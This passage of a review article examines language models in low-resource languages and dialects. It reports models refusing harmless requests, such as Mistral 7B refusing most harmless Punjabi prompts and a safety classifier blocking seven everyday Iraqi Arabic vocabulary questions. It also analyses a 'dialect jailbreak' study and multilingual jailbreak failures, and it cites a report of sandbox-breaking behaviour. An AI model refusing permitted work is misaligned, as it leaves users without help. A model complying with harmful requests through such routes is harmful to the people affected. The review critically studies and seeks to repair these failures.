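where each *r* is the harmful average minus the harmless average. In Qwen2.5 the share was about −1% for literal translations into both Swahili and Amharic. A negative share means that harmful requests scored slightly lower on the English signal than harmless ones did. Aziz and colleagues tested both languages on a Qwen2.5 model of about the same size, at almost the same layer, and found that harmful requests clearly scored higher.

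Differences in the requests may explain that contradiction, since Oppong and colleagues used questions from a set called Do-Not-Answer, while Aziz and colleagues used commands from other safety tests. The signals also differed, with one taken from English alone and the other from ten languages. The model and the language can't easily explain the contradiction. A direct comparison would require running both methods on the same requests.

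The two explanations also conflict less than their names suggest. A weaker harm signal, a lower score and poorer separation all describe a model that picks up some evidence of harm in a low-resource language, but less than in English. Models seem unlikely to miss harm completely in most of the languages tested. Whether a model detects harm poorly or acts on it poorly matters mainly for choosing a fix, because strengthening the link between detection and refusal can't help when the model hasn't detected the harm.

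### Refusing harmless requests

A model with weaker safety training in a language may still refuse many harmless requests in it. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated 500 prompts into each language, including 125 harmless questions such as what the capital of Kerala is. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Llama 4, a newer model, refused 23.2% in Telugu. Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini had the lowest refusal rates.

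Mistral 7B was also one of the least safe models in the study. Across all prompts and languages, 45.5% of its answers were unsafe and 35.3% were refusals, so its high refusal rate did not mean it was refusing the right prompts. It could refuse a simple question in Punjabi, yet it often gave unsafe answers to harmful questions.

The best-known figure from *IndicSafe* makes the models look more inconsistent than they are. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that a model's answers received the same safety label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts, and conclude that judgments diverge nearly 90% of the time. But one different label out of 12 is enough to count as disagreement. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of receiving a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time.

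The labels also overlap, because the judge, GPT-4o, could mark an appropriate refusal as either "safe" or "refusal". It labelled one Kannada reply that discouraged arson as safe and another that declined to teach shoplifting as a refusal. Two equally good refusals in different languages could therefore count as a disagreement. The researchers also capped answers at 200 tokens, and the judge marked at least one cut-off reply as ambiguous. The cap probably had the most effect on scripts that need more tokens per word. These flaws matter less for the refusals of harmless prompts, where the differences between languages are large.

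The gap can also favour the low-resource language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] tends to...", in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either. Zhang and colleagues regard the English refusals as mistakes, since completing such a sentence need not harm anyone, so by their standard GPT-5.2 served Swahili users better.

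Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular English words trigger GPT-5.2's refusals. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The researchers also report a 17.8% refusal rate for "Black person", but each group appeared in 50 sentences, so its refusal rate should be a multiple of 2%. The figure may instead be a share of all refusals, since 30 of 169 is 17.8%. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

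GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity contained stereotypes in 39.2% of cases in English and 51.2% in Swahili. The test had about 600 such sentences in each language, and the model's 104 refusals in English presumably counted as free of stereotypes. Leaving them out raises the English rate to about 47%, which removes most of the gap. So when the model answered, it seems to have been nearly as likely to stereotype in English as in Swahili.

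Machine translation is a weakness of this study too. Native speakers found unnatural phrasing throughout and some wrong names for groups, including an invented Swahili word for "Sikh". A wrong name can't trigger a refusal that depends on the right one, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that the contrast in refusals doesn't depend on translation quality. But such errors are unlikely to explain a difference of 169 to zero.

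### Literal translations and local wording

Translated prompts, like dialect text generated by rules, may not resemble what people say. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting each prompt to its language and culture, because a literal translation can, for example, keep English names and so mix languages.

Oppong and colleagues tested whether local wording affects refusals. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate. Native speakers corrected the translations, then reworded each question as people in their community might ask it, keeping its intent. The researchers compared the corrected translations with the reworded questions by how much probability four small models assigned to standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent.

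| Language | Literal translation (%) | Local wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hausa | 3.57 | 3.95 |
| Swahili | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Twi | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The average was 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for local wording, so phrasing made almost no difference. The internal direction separating harmful from harmless requests was also nearly the same for both versions, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996.

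Oppong and colleagues infer from the low percentages that the models failed to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. But a model can refuse in other words or in another language, and the researchers acknowledge that garbled output also lowers the percentages. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable than the percentages themselves, although the rates were so close to zero that local wording could hardly reduce refusals further.

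A model that refuses more often would make a better test. *LSR* (2026) used harmful requests written in four West African languages and framed as native speakers might frame them, and refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. Aziz and colleagues found a similar refusal rate, 43.9%, with translated requests in other low-resource languages. The similarity suggests that poor translation isn't the main cause of the drop, but separating the effect of wording from that of language would require testing both wordings on the same model.

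## Does safety training carry over to dialects of a well-covered language?

Leading models understand most of what people write in African American English and Iraqi Arabic, which are dialects of languages with abundant training text. But safety training probably contains little dialect, and studies from 2026 report that models sometimes answer harmful requests in dialect and refuse harmless ones. One reports that dialect made a model much less likely to refuse, and another found that a leading model refused to explain everyday dialect words.

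### Do models refuse less when users write in dialect?

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a "dialect jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that lowered the chance of a refusal to near zero. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, and gave the models information about the user in two ways. Some prompts began with a short bio, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." Others had no bio but gave the instruction in African American English ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control was an instruction in standard English with no bio.

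The instruction was followed by the opening of a Wikipedia sentence for the model to complete, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". The 2,219 openings concerned gender, race, religion and politics. They were in standard English in every version, so only the instruction was in dialect.

Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come from Gemma alone. The table covers the 2,201 openings in that analysis.

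| Instruction | Refused or evaded (%) | Evasions | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no bio (control) | 4.5 | 95 | 5 |
| African American English, no bio | 5.4 | 116 | 3 |
| Singlish, no bio | 0.8 | 16 | 2 |
| Standard English, white bio | 20.7 | 440 | 15 |
| Standard English, Singaporean bio | 18.8 | 408 | 6 |
| Standard English, Black bio | 28.9 | 630 | 7 |

The fall from 28.9% with a Black bio to 5.4% with African American English looks like an effect of dialect, but the prompts also differ in whether they contain a bio. The control makes it possible to separate the two changes:

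5.4 − 28.9 = (4.5 − 28.9) + (5.4 − 4.5) = −24.4 + 0.9

Removing the bio lowered the rate by 24.4 points. Adding the dialect then raised it by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Singlish lowered the rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, but removing the bio accounts for 14 points of the 18-point difference between the Singaporean bio and Singlish.

Haq and Saldías' regression obscures this because its "implicit dialect" category includes the control prompt, which contains no dialect. Its main estimate, a fall of 4.17 in the log-odds of refusal, applies to the white group, whose "implicit" prompt is that control. The estimate therefore compares standard English without a bio to standard English with one.

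The "near zero" figure also comes from the regression, which probably predicts the rate for a typical opening. About two thirds of the openings drew no refusal in any version, so the predicted rate is close to zero even though Gemma refused or evaded 5.4% of the prompts in African American English.

Singlish may have had an effect of its own, but Haq and Saldías used a single Singlish instruction with every opening. Its request to "write one short sentence answer" may be clearer than the control's "Write a short one-sentence response". Separating the effect of dialect from that of phrasing would require several wordings in each dialect, preferably written by native speakers.

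The bios had a much larger effect than dialect. Changing "White" to "Black" in a bio raised the rate by 8 points, with the task and the user's job unchanged. Haq and Saldías point out that chat products can store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so a user might trigger this effect without mentioning race again. They also describe earlier work by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often from users whose bios suggested little education, poor English or a home outside the United States.

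### Refusals that were mostly questions

Of the 1,743 Gemma responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Their search terms included "I cannot" and "violates my policy", but also "please provide", "I don't understand" and "provide the full prompt". Counting evasions as failures is reasonable, since the user still has no answer. But a fragment such as "Post-colonial anarchism is therefore clearly distinct from" looks like an unfinished message, and it can lead to a request for the rest without triggering any safeguard.

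Real confusion could affect some versions of a prompt more than others, even when the fragment is the same. Haq and Saldías argue that it would affect every version equally, but a bio makes the message look more like the start of a conversation, where people normally finish their sentences. Gemma ended one answer to a prompt with a Black bio by saying "Good luck with your sales work", so the bio did make Gemma more conversational.

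Political openings drew the most refusals, as expected if the model has a safeguard for sensitive subjects. However, several of the political openings that Haq and Saldías quote are abstract fragments about varieties of anarchism, which may be harder to recognise as sentences to complete. The outright refusals would be better evidence of a safeguard, but only ten came from prompts without a bio, and five of those were from the control.

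None of the requests was harmful, so the experiment could not test whether Gemma complies with unsafe ones. One request, for example, was to complete an encyclopedia sentence about anarchism in Egypt. Gemma's lower refusal rate for Singlish therefore means that it over-refused less, and Singlish users got slightly better service. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that their result may not extend to malicious requests.

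### Did the answers become harsher?

Haq and Saldías also report that dialect users got "less sanitized" answers. They used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text presents its subject in a negative light, and calculated

tone gap = negativity of the answer − negativity of the Wikipedia text

On this measure, answers to African American English were 0.006 more negative than answers to the control, and those to Singlish were 0.016 more negative. Both probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a reader would be unlikely to notice either difference in a single answer. The difference between prompts with and without a bio was larger, at 0.023, but the group without a bio again includes the control.

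One of the study's examples doesn't support its conclusion. It concerns Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who went to prison for misusing campaign funds. Haq and Saldías write that dialect prompts drew blunter answers, and quote one stating that he served "before being convicted of corruption charges in 2013". But their appendix lists that answer as Qwen's response to the control prompt. Gemma's answer to the Singlish prompt identified him as the son of Reverend Jesse Jackson and didn't mention the conviction.

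The claim that dialect also made the answers closer to Wikipedia holds only for Singlish when the answers are compared with the control's. On a similarity score averaging about 0.88, answers to Singlish scored 0.007 higher than the control's, and answers to African American English scored 0.003 lower.

### Harmful requests in dialect

Adversarial studies have reported that models sometimes comply with harmful requests written in a dialect when they would refuse the same requests in the standard variety. How often this happens in ordinary use is much less clear. The high failure rates in languages such as Yoruba and Tajik are a poor guide, because a dialect usually shares far more words and grammar than those languages do with the variety that safety training covers.

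Training could produce such failures. One reward model favoured giving out an iPhone PIN only when the question was in African American English. A chat model trained with it might learn the same inconsistency, though Mire and colleagues didn't train one to find out. Mizan's safety tasks include some harmful requests in Iraqi Arabic, but human judges have not yet scored the answers.

### Seven everyday Iraqi words

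Mizan revealed the opposite failure when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven harmless questions about ordinary Iraqi Arabic. The questions were about the words for "now" (*hassa*), "good" (*khosh*), "children" (*jahhal*) and "tea house" (*chaykhana*), a friendly form of address (*ya-m'awwad*), and two small grammatical words (*da*, which marks a continuing action, and *chan*, a form of "to be"). Each time, the model returned no text, only a notice that classed the request as prohibited "cyber" content.

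Alseelawi and Aljumaily got the same seven refusals in three separate runs, and allowing answers four times as long made no difference. They also got the same notice whether they reached the model through an intermediary or directly from Anthropic. None of the 26 other systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused any of the 190 automatically scored questions.

Six of Fable 5's seven refusals were among the 50 questions on understanding Iraqi Arabic, a rate of 12%. If it had answered all seven correctly, its overall Iraqi score would have been about 82, level with Opus 5, instead of 77.3.

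A filter outside the model is a more likely cause than the one Alseelawi and Aljumaily propose, which is safety training that leaves out dialects. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor interactions and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A short question about a dialect word that the classifier had rarely seen might not look clearly safe.

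The evidence for a classifier is circumstantial but fairly strong. The notices gave the category as "cyber", a subject the classifiers cover, and the model produced no text of its own. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account that its API would return a reason for refusing a flagged request, which fits what Alseelawi and Aljumaily received. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. If it answered the seven questions, that would suggest that the classifier, rather than the model's training, caused the refusals. In that case, the model's own safety training may still have carried over to Iraqi Arabic.

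It is also not certain that dialect was the trigger. Fable 5 refused no questions in Modern Standard Arabic, but only 20 of those tested understanding of the language. If the filter blocked such questions at a rate of 12% in both varieties, the chance of it blocking none of the 20 would be

(1 − 0.12)²⁰ ≈ 0.08

An 8% chance is low but not negligible. A direct test would be to ask about standard Arabic words in the same form as the seven refused questions.

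The effect of a block depends on how people use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), blocked queries receive a response from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who asks the chat app what *khosh* means would probably get an answer, along with a notice that Fable 5 had been blocked. A company that built an Iraqi Arabic service on the API could get an empty reply, as the researchers did, unless it had set up another model to take over.

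Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request was presumably even lower, which makes a 12% refusal rate on simple vocabulary questions unusually high. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, it introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mizan's results came out in September, so the new classifier may have contributed to the refusals.

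Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% less than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, and about 60% less on cybersecurity. Those tests covered the company's chat app, its coding tool and Cowork, its product for office work. Much of the improvement may therefore be in programming, and total blocks could fall by that much without any change for Iraqi Arabic. No published retest appears to show whether Fable 5.2 still refuses the seven questions.

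### Does dialect sound rude or angry to a model?

Filters can also misclassify dialect as abuse. In 2019, researchers reported that software for moderating social media labelled posts in African American English as offensive more often than posts in mainstream English. Haq and Saldías cite two later studies that found similar problems. Ball-Burack and colleagues (2021) found that software for detecting harmful tweets disproportionately flagged text resembling the dialect, even when it didn't mention race. Harris and colleagues (2022) found that grammar and word choice associated with the dialect could change whether a classifier labelled a text as hate speech.

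Those systems had one narrow task, so their error rates are weak evidence about current chat models. But a chat product may use separate classifiers to screen messages, as Anthropic does, and when one blocks a message, the main model's ability to understand it doesn't help the user.

Language models can also misread a writer's feelings. Haq and Saldías describe a 2023 study by Deas and colleagues in which models often distorted the sentiment of text in African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English rewrite of each. The models rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including aggression, calmness, rudeness and politeness. All three rated the original tweets as more aggressive and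 ruder, on average, than the rewrites.

The models may have been reacting partly to words that the rewrites left out. Harvey and colleagues appear to have criticised these same rewrites for being more formal and containing less swearing than the originals. A person would also call a tweet ruder if it had more swear words. Rewrites that kept the swearing and the casual style would show how much of the apparent anger comes from the dialect itself.

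One of Kondapally and colleagues' measures also exaggerates the evidence of bias. It averages the size of the difference between the two ratings in each pair, ignoring which version scored higher. For Llama's rudeness ratings, the average difference was 0.23, where 0 would mean that every pair got identical ratings. But two versions of a tweet in the same dialect would probably get slightly different ratings too, so even an unbiased model would score above zero. The study didn't measure how much ratings differ within a dialect. The average ratings for each version are better evidence because random differences tend to cancel out.

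If a model mistakes an ordinary request for an angry one, it might try to calm the user down instead of doing the task, or treat a harmless question as a threat. Kondapally and colleagues asked only for ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether either happens.

### Judging the person instead of the request

A model can also draw conclusions about the writer from dialect. The best-known study of this is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024). As Kondapally and colleagues describe it, the researchers showed models a text in African American English or standard English and had them complete a sentence about the person who would say it. The models attached more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", to speakers of African American English. This happened whether the two texts had the same meaning or differed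 in topic, as real tweets do.

Training with human feedback didn't remove the prejudice. Haq and Saldías note that newer models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when the prompt named the group, but made negative judgments when only the dialect suggested the group. The training had apparently taught the models to respond differently to a named group without changing what they associated with its dialect.

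The pattern also appears in German. In a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues, summarised by Kondapally and colleagues, models attached more negative traits to certain German dialects than to Standard German when the texts had the same meaning. The swearing in one collection of American tweets is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect.

Kondapally and colleagues also had their three models rate intelligence, laziness, sophistication and articulation. They measured the difference between the two versions as

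*d* = average difference in rating / standard deviation of the differences

so *d* is 0.6 if the standard version scores 0.6 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of one point. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated each tweet separately, the values for articulation were between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English, while determination showed almost no difference. Three quarters of Llama's values were below 0.5.

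The gaps widened when a model was given both versions of a tweet together. In DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by 52% on average. This may be because direct comparison makes differences in polish more noticeable. Articulation, incoherence and unsophistication were among the traits with the largest gaps. Making a text more formal would affect all three, so some of the effect may come from register rather than dialect.

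Side-by-side comparison matters most when a model ranks people, for example by sorting job applications or student essays. An assistant usually reads one user's message at a time, which is closer to the separate ratings, where the gaps were smaller. A low rating for intelligence doesn't necessarily affect the help a user gets, but an employer's system might interpret an applicant's answer correctly and still rank it lower because of the dialect.

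Telling the models which dialect they were reading had mixed effects. It widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in side-by-side ratings, but made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased in separate ratings. Kondapally and colleagues say the widening contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models spoke well of African Americans when the group was named. But "AAVE" names a way of speaking rather than a group of people, and safety training may well have taught models to be careful about the group without teaching them anything about the dialect.

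## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

Newer speech recognisers haven't reliably closed the gaps between accents, and having language models read dialect one character at a time made no clear difference. Other remedies have worked better, though most have drawbacks that their main results don't show.

### Training on the variety

In *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025) collected 42.58 hours of Jamaican music in 30-second clips with hand-typed transcripts. They used the clips to fine-tune (continue training) four sizes of Whisper on Jamaican Patois, a creole related to English. The table gives the lowest word error rate (%) for each model size and amount of audio.

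| Hours of audio | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 69 | 51 | 40 |
| 35 | 73 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| 40 | 70 | 58 | 41 | 30 |

Whisper Large, which Madden and colleagues did not fine-tune, had an error rate of 89%. The fall from 89% to 30% therefore compares two different models, and the researchers give no score for Medium before fine-tuning. Still, even the fine-tuned Tiny did better than Large. The clips are songs with instruments behind the voice, so the 30% is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe a phone call. The researchers also don't explain how they chose the test clips, and if a chorus appeared in both training and test clips, the results would look better than they should.

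They summarised the 12 results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts the error rate from the size of the model and the amount of data:

WER = 158.06 × *M*^−0.255 × *D*^−0.269

Here *M* is the number of parameters and *D* the hours of audio. Doubling the audio cuts the error rate by about 17% (2^−0.269 ≈ 0.83), and doubling the number of parameters cuts it by about 16% (2^−0.255 ≈ 0.84). Both methods reduce errors slowly. Halving the error rate with data alone would take about 13 times as many hours of audio (2^(1/0.269) ≈ 13).

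The scaling law's exponents for data and model size are nearly equal, so it doesn't show that more data helps more than a larger model. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites it as evidence for that claim. More data requires people to transcribe the extra audio, while a larger model needs more computing every time it runs. TRIDENT has to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which is a better reason to choose the smaller model.

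The law predicts that going from 20 to 40 hours will cut errors by 17% at every model size, but the actual cut grew with size, from 11% for Tiny to 16% for Base, 20% for Small and 25% for Medium. Larger models may therefore make better use of new data than the law predicts.

Other languages improve at different rates. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that Whisper's error rate on Swahili fell from 51% after one hour of training audio to 17% after 400, a relative drop of about 12% each time the audio doubled. The error rate of Meta's MMS on Bemba, a Zambian language, fell from 54% to 37% over 100 hours, only about 5% per doubling. For most languages, Whisper improved fastest in the first 50 hours, so a small collection is worth making even if a large one isn't possible.

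Fine-tuning can make a model worse at what it did well before. Madden and colleagues didn't test their models on standard English afterwards, which matters because many Jamaicans use both varieties in one conversation.

### Steering a model as it runs

Another approach changes a language model's internal states while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used this method to make six open models continue dialect text in dialect.

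Its researchers first audited how far dialect changes a model's judgement. They took 17,479 tweets in African American English, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each into standard English and then back into dialect, and asked the models whether each version was positive, negative or neutral. Their measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance, is

cDGI = P(original label = standard label, given that original label = back-translated label)

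The condition leaves out many tweets whose meaning changed in translation, since a changed meaning would probably have changed the back-translated version's label too. The researchers also required native speakers to have judged the back-translation natural. A score of 1 means that switching to standard English never changed the label.

Scores ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers conclude that dialect decides the label for 13% to 48% of these tweets. The upper figure is misleading because Llama's labels were unstable whatever the dialect. The researchers' other results imply that Llama gave the original and the back-translation, both in dialect, the same label only about half the time. It gave the original and the standard version the same label 47% of the time. For Gemma 3, these figures are about 95% and 85%, so the change of dialect did affect its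 labels.

To steer a model, the researchers averaged the difference between its internal states for the dialect and standard versions of 7,000 texts. This gave a direction *v* in each layer that points from standard English toward the dialect. They then scrambled the dialect words in a text, restored the normal state one layer at a time, and chose the four layers where restoring it did most to shift the model toward dialect continuations. In those layers they changed each state *h* to

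*h*′ = *h* + *βwv*

where *β* sets the overall strength and *w* gives more weight to the layers that mattered most.

On a held-out test, the unsteered models chose the dialect continuation of a dialect text 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning and 5 to 10 for putting four worked examples in the prompt. A plain instruction raised it by only 2 to 6 points, but the instruction was to judge by meaning and ignore dialect-specific wording, rather than to match the writer's dialect.

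The side effects were mostly small. Scores on general-knowledge and arithmetic tests moved by at most 2.5 points, within the margin of error. Standard English became up to 5% harder for five of the models to predict, and 19% harder for Phi-3. Three speakers of African American English, all on the research team, compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which were steered. They thought the steered continuation matched the dialect better in 73% of judgements, and the unsteered one in 10%.

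A model's preference for standard continuations isn't evidence that it misunderstands dialect. The measured size of the preference also depends on where the researchers cut each tweet. When they moved the cut to the midpoint, Phi-4 went from choosing the dialect continuation 40% of the time to 60%. They attribute this to awkward joins, which made the model less likely to choose mismatched continuations. The preference matters most when a program finishes the user's sentence, because the program is replacing the user's voice.

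The sentiment test comes closer to measuring understanding. Steering raised the agreement between a model's labels for the dialect and standard versions of a text by 4 to 14 points. But a model that mislabels both versions also counts as consistent, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Testing the steered models on ReDial would show whether they also answer more dialect requests correctly.

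### Rewriting into the standard variety first

A developer can have one model translate a message into standard English before another answers it. This works with commercial models whose internal states the developer can't access. It could help most when the problem lies in a weaker component, such as the product search behind a shopping assistant or a safety filter trained on little text in the dialect.

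But the translator has to understand the dialect. If it turns "He be working late" into "He is working late", later steps can't recover the user's meaning, which is that he regularly works late. Sending the original along with the translation would reduce that risk.

A separate sentiment classifier gives a rough measure of how much translation into standard English changes the tweets. It labeled 19% of them differently after translation. Most of those changes were to or from neutral, and only 2.5% of all the tweets flipped between positive and negative. Of the 444 that flipped, 357 went from negative in dialect to positive in translation. In some of these cases, the translation may have been fine and the classifier may have misread the dialect. Three native speakers also checked 2,000 translations, but the reported 91.3% "semantic agreement" is how often they gave the same answer, not how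 often the translation kept the meaning.

The translator's safety filter can also block a request before the main model receives it, though this is rare. Gemini's filter blocked ten of the 17,495 tweets the researchers submitted.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that rewriting erases the dialect. This objection is strong when the output is the user's own email or story, but weaker when the user only wants to reschedule a dinner and never sees the rewritten request.

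### Asking the user, or calling in a person

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask. With the calendar request, it could ask "Just tonight, or every weekday?", and nobody would have to interpret "be". But questions take up the user's time, as the longer calls in the *τ-Elicitation* tests showed, and the people who have to answer them are mostly those the system already understands badly.

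A person may have to take over urgent calls. TRIDENT is meant for disasters such as hurricanes, when callers have to wait for a dispatcher. It is based on the premise that people under stress shift from standard English toward creole, which speech recognisers transcribe worst, so a poor transcript may itself be a sign of crisis. Each waiting caller describes the emergency for 15 to 30 seconds. The system then scores the recogniser's confidence, the urgency of the transcript, and the distress in the voice, judged by pitch, loudness and steadiness. A dispatcher still handles every call, in an order based on the scores. Calls with a low-confidence transcript are queued as follows.

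| Transcript content | Voice | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Distressed | Immediate |
| Not urgent | Distressed | Immediate |
| Urgent | Calm | Elevated |
| Not urgent | Calm | Standard, with an audio check |

The last row is a serious weakness. If a nurse calmly reports in Patois that a patient has collapsed, and the recogniser garbles the words that convey the urgency, her call waits with reports of potholes. When a caller always speaks Patois, the recogniser produces a poor transcript whether she is calm or distressed, so the poor transcript doesn't indicate her state of mind. Having a dispatcher listen to every low-confidence call before the routine ones would protect the nurse, but it would give dispatchers more work when they are busiest.

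A recogniser can also assign high confidence to a wrong transcript, as when Whisper turned a remark about sea monkeys into a fluent sentence nobody had said. TRIDENT's confidence score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the recogniser gave to its chosen tokens, so a fluent but invented sentence could still score highly.

Galbraith and colleagues haven't tested the design on real emergency calls or with dispatchers. They fine-tuned the recogniser on broadcast speech because no collection of Caribbean emergency calls exists. They also cite research in which software identified emotions correctly 63% of the time on a standard test but only 46% in real emergency calls, so its output is a poor basis for ranking callers by distress.

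### Repairing refusals across languages

If a model correctly interprets a harmful request in Swahili but answers it anyway, better comprehension won't by itself fix the problem. Two methods published in August 2026 are designed to extend a model's refusals in English to other languages.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, trained only the parts of a model most involved in refusing. They ranked its neurons, the individual units in each layer, by how much they contributed to refusals, and discarded those that mattered equally for harmless requests. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons tended to be active together or if altering one changed the other. They trained only the English set of these "safety pathways", which makes up less than 1% of the model's parameters, using refusals in English and in translation.

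The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that GPT-4o judged harmful, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Language | AdvBench-x, before | AdvBench-x, after | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 0.6 | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 12.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Korean | 19.2 | 0.6 | 52.4 | 2.0 |
| Bengali | 40.1 | 2.1 | 49.5 | 10.8 |
| Swahili | 48.6 | 1.4 | 37.8 | 5.7 |

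The choice of pathways mattered more for some models than for others. Averaged over 12 languages, training the chosen pathways lowered Llama's rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, but training a random set of the same size also lowered it to 9.0%. For Qwen3 8B, the random set lowered the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while the chosen pathways lowered it to 8.3%. The repair also worked in languages missing from the training data. When the researchers left out five languages one at a time, Gemma 2 9B's average rate in the missing language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

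Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that sound dangerous. Refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. The researchers consider these rates comparable to the original models', although Qwen's more than tripled. The models also refused very few exam questions in several languages, but exam questions seldom sound dangerous. Neither check shows whether the models now refuse innocent questions about medicines or knives when asked in Swahili.

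Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, avoids training altogether. The method takes the direction *v* from harmless to harmful English prompts and, in one layer, changes the internal state *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *α* − *h* · *v*) *v*

The formula sets a minimum harmfulness score of *α*. It raises any state that scores below *α* to that level and leaves the rest unchanged. This suits the problem Aziz and colleagues described, in which harmful requests in low-resource languages score too low to trigger a refusal. But the formula also raises the scores of harmless requests to *α*, so over-refusal is a built-in risk.

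Faruna measured it with 50 harmless prompts in each language. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Language | Rise in refusals of harmful requests (points) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Igala | 75 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Igala | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yoruba | 35 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hausa | 51 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | Igala | 81 | 100 |
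| Llama 3.1 70B | Yoruba | 100 | Not measured |

Llama 3 8B refused every harmless request in Igala, a Nigerian language, so its 81-point gain is useless. A variant that strengthens a single internal feature disrupted that model's answers less, but Faruna didn't count how many harmless requests the model refused with it. That count is also missing for the largest model, which had the most impressive gains.

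Faruna read 128 outputs and found that the smaller models' apparent refusals mostly expressed uncertainty about the language rather than a refusal to help with harm. But on Llama 3.1 70B, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine.

In Arabic, the method lowered refusals instead of raising them, by 10 points on Qwen2.5 7B and 20 points on Llama 3.1 70B. Faruna warns against using the English direction for Arabic. Neither method has a published result for a dialect such as Iraqi Arabic.

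### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

Understanding a dialect and replying in it are separate abilities, and speakers seem to want the first more. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Voice assistants that understand dialect appealed to 71% of respondents, while those that answer in dialect appealed to 48%. For chatbots, the shares were 52% and 34%. Some respondents worried that the output wouldn't represent their own dialect accurately, and 59% opposed spellcheckers for their dialect. Over a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect, but excluding this group hardly changed the ranking of technologies.

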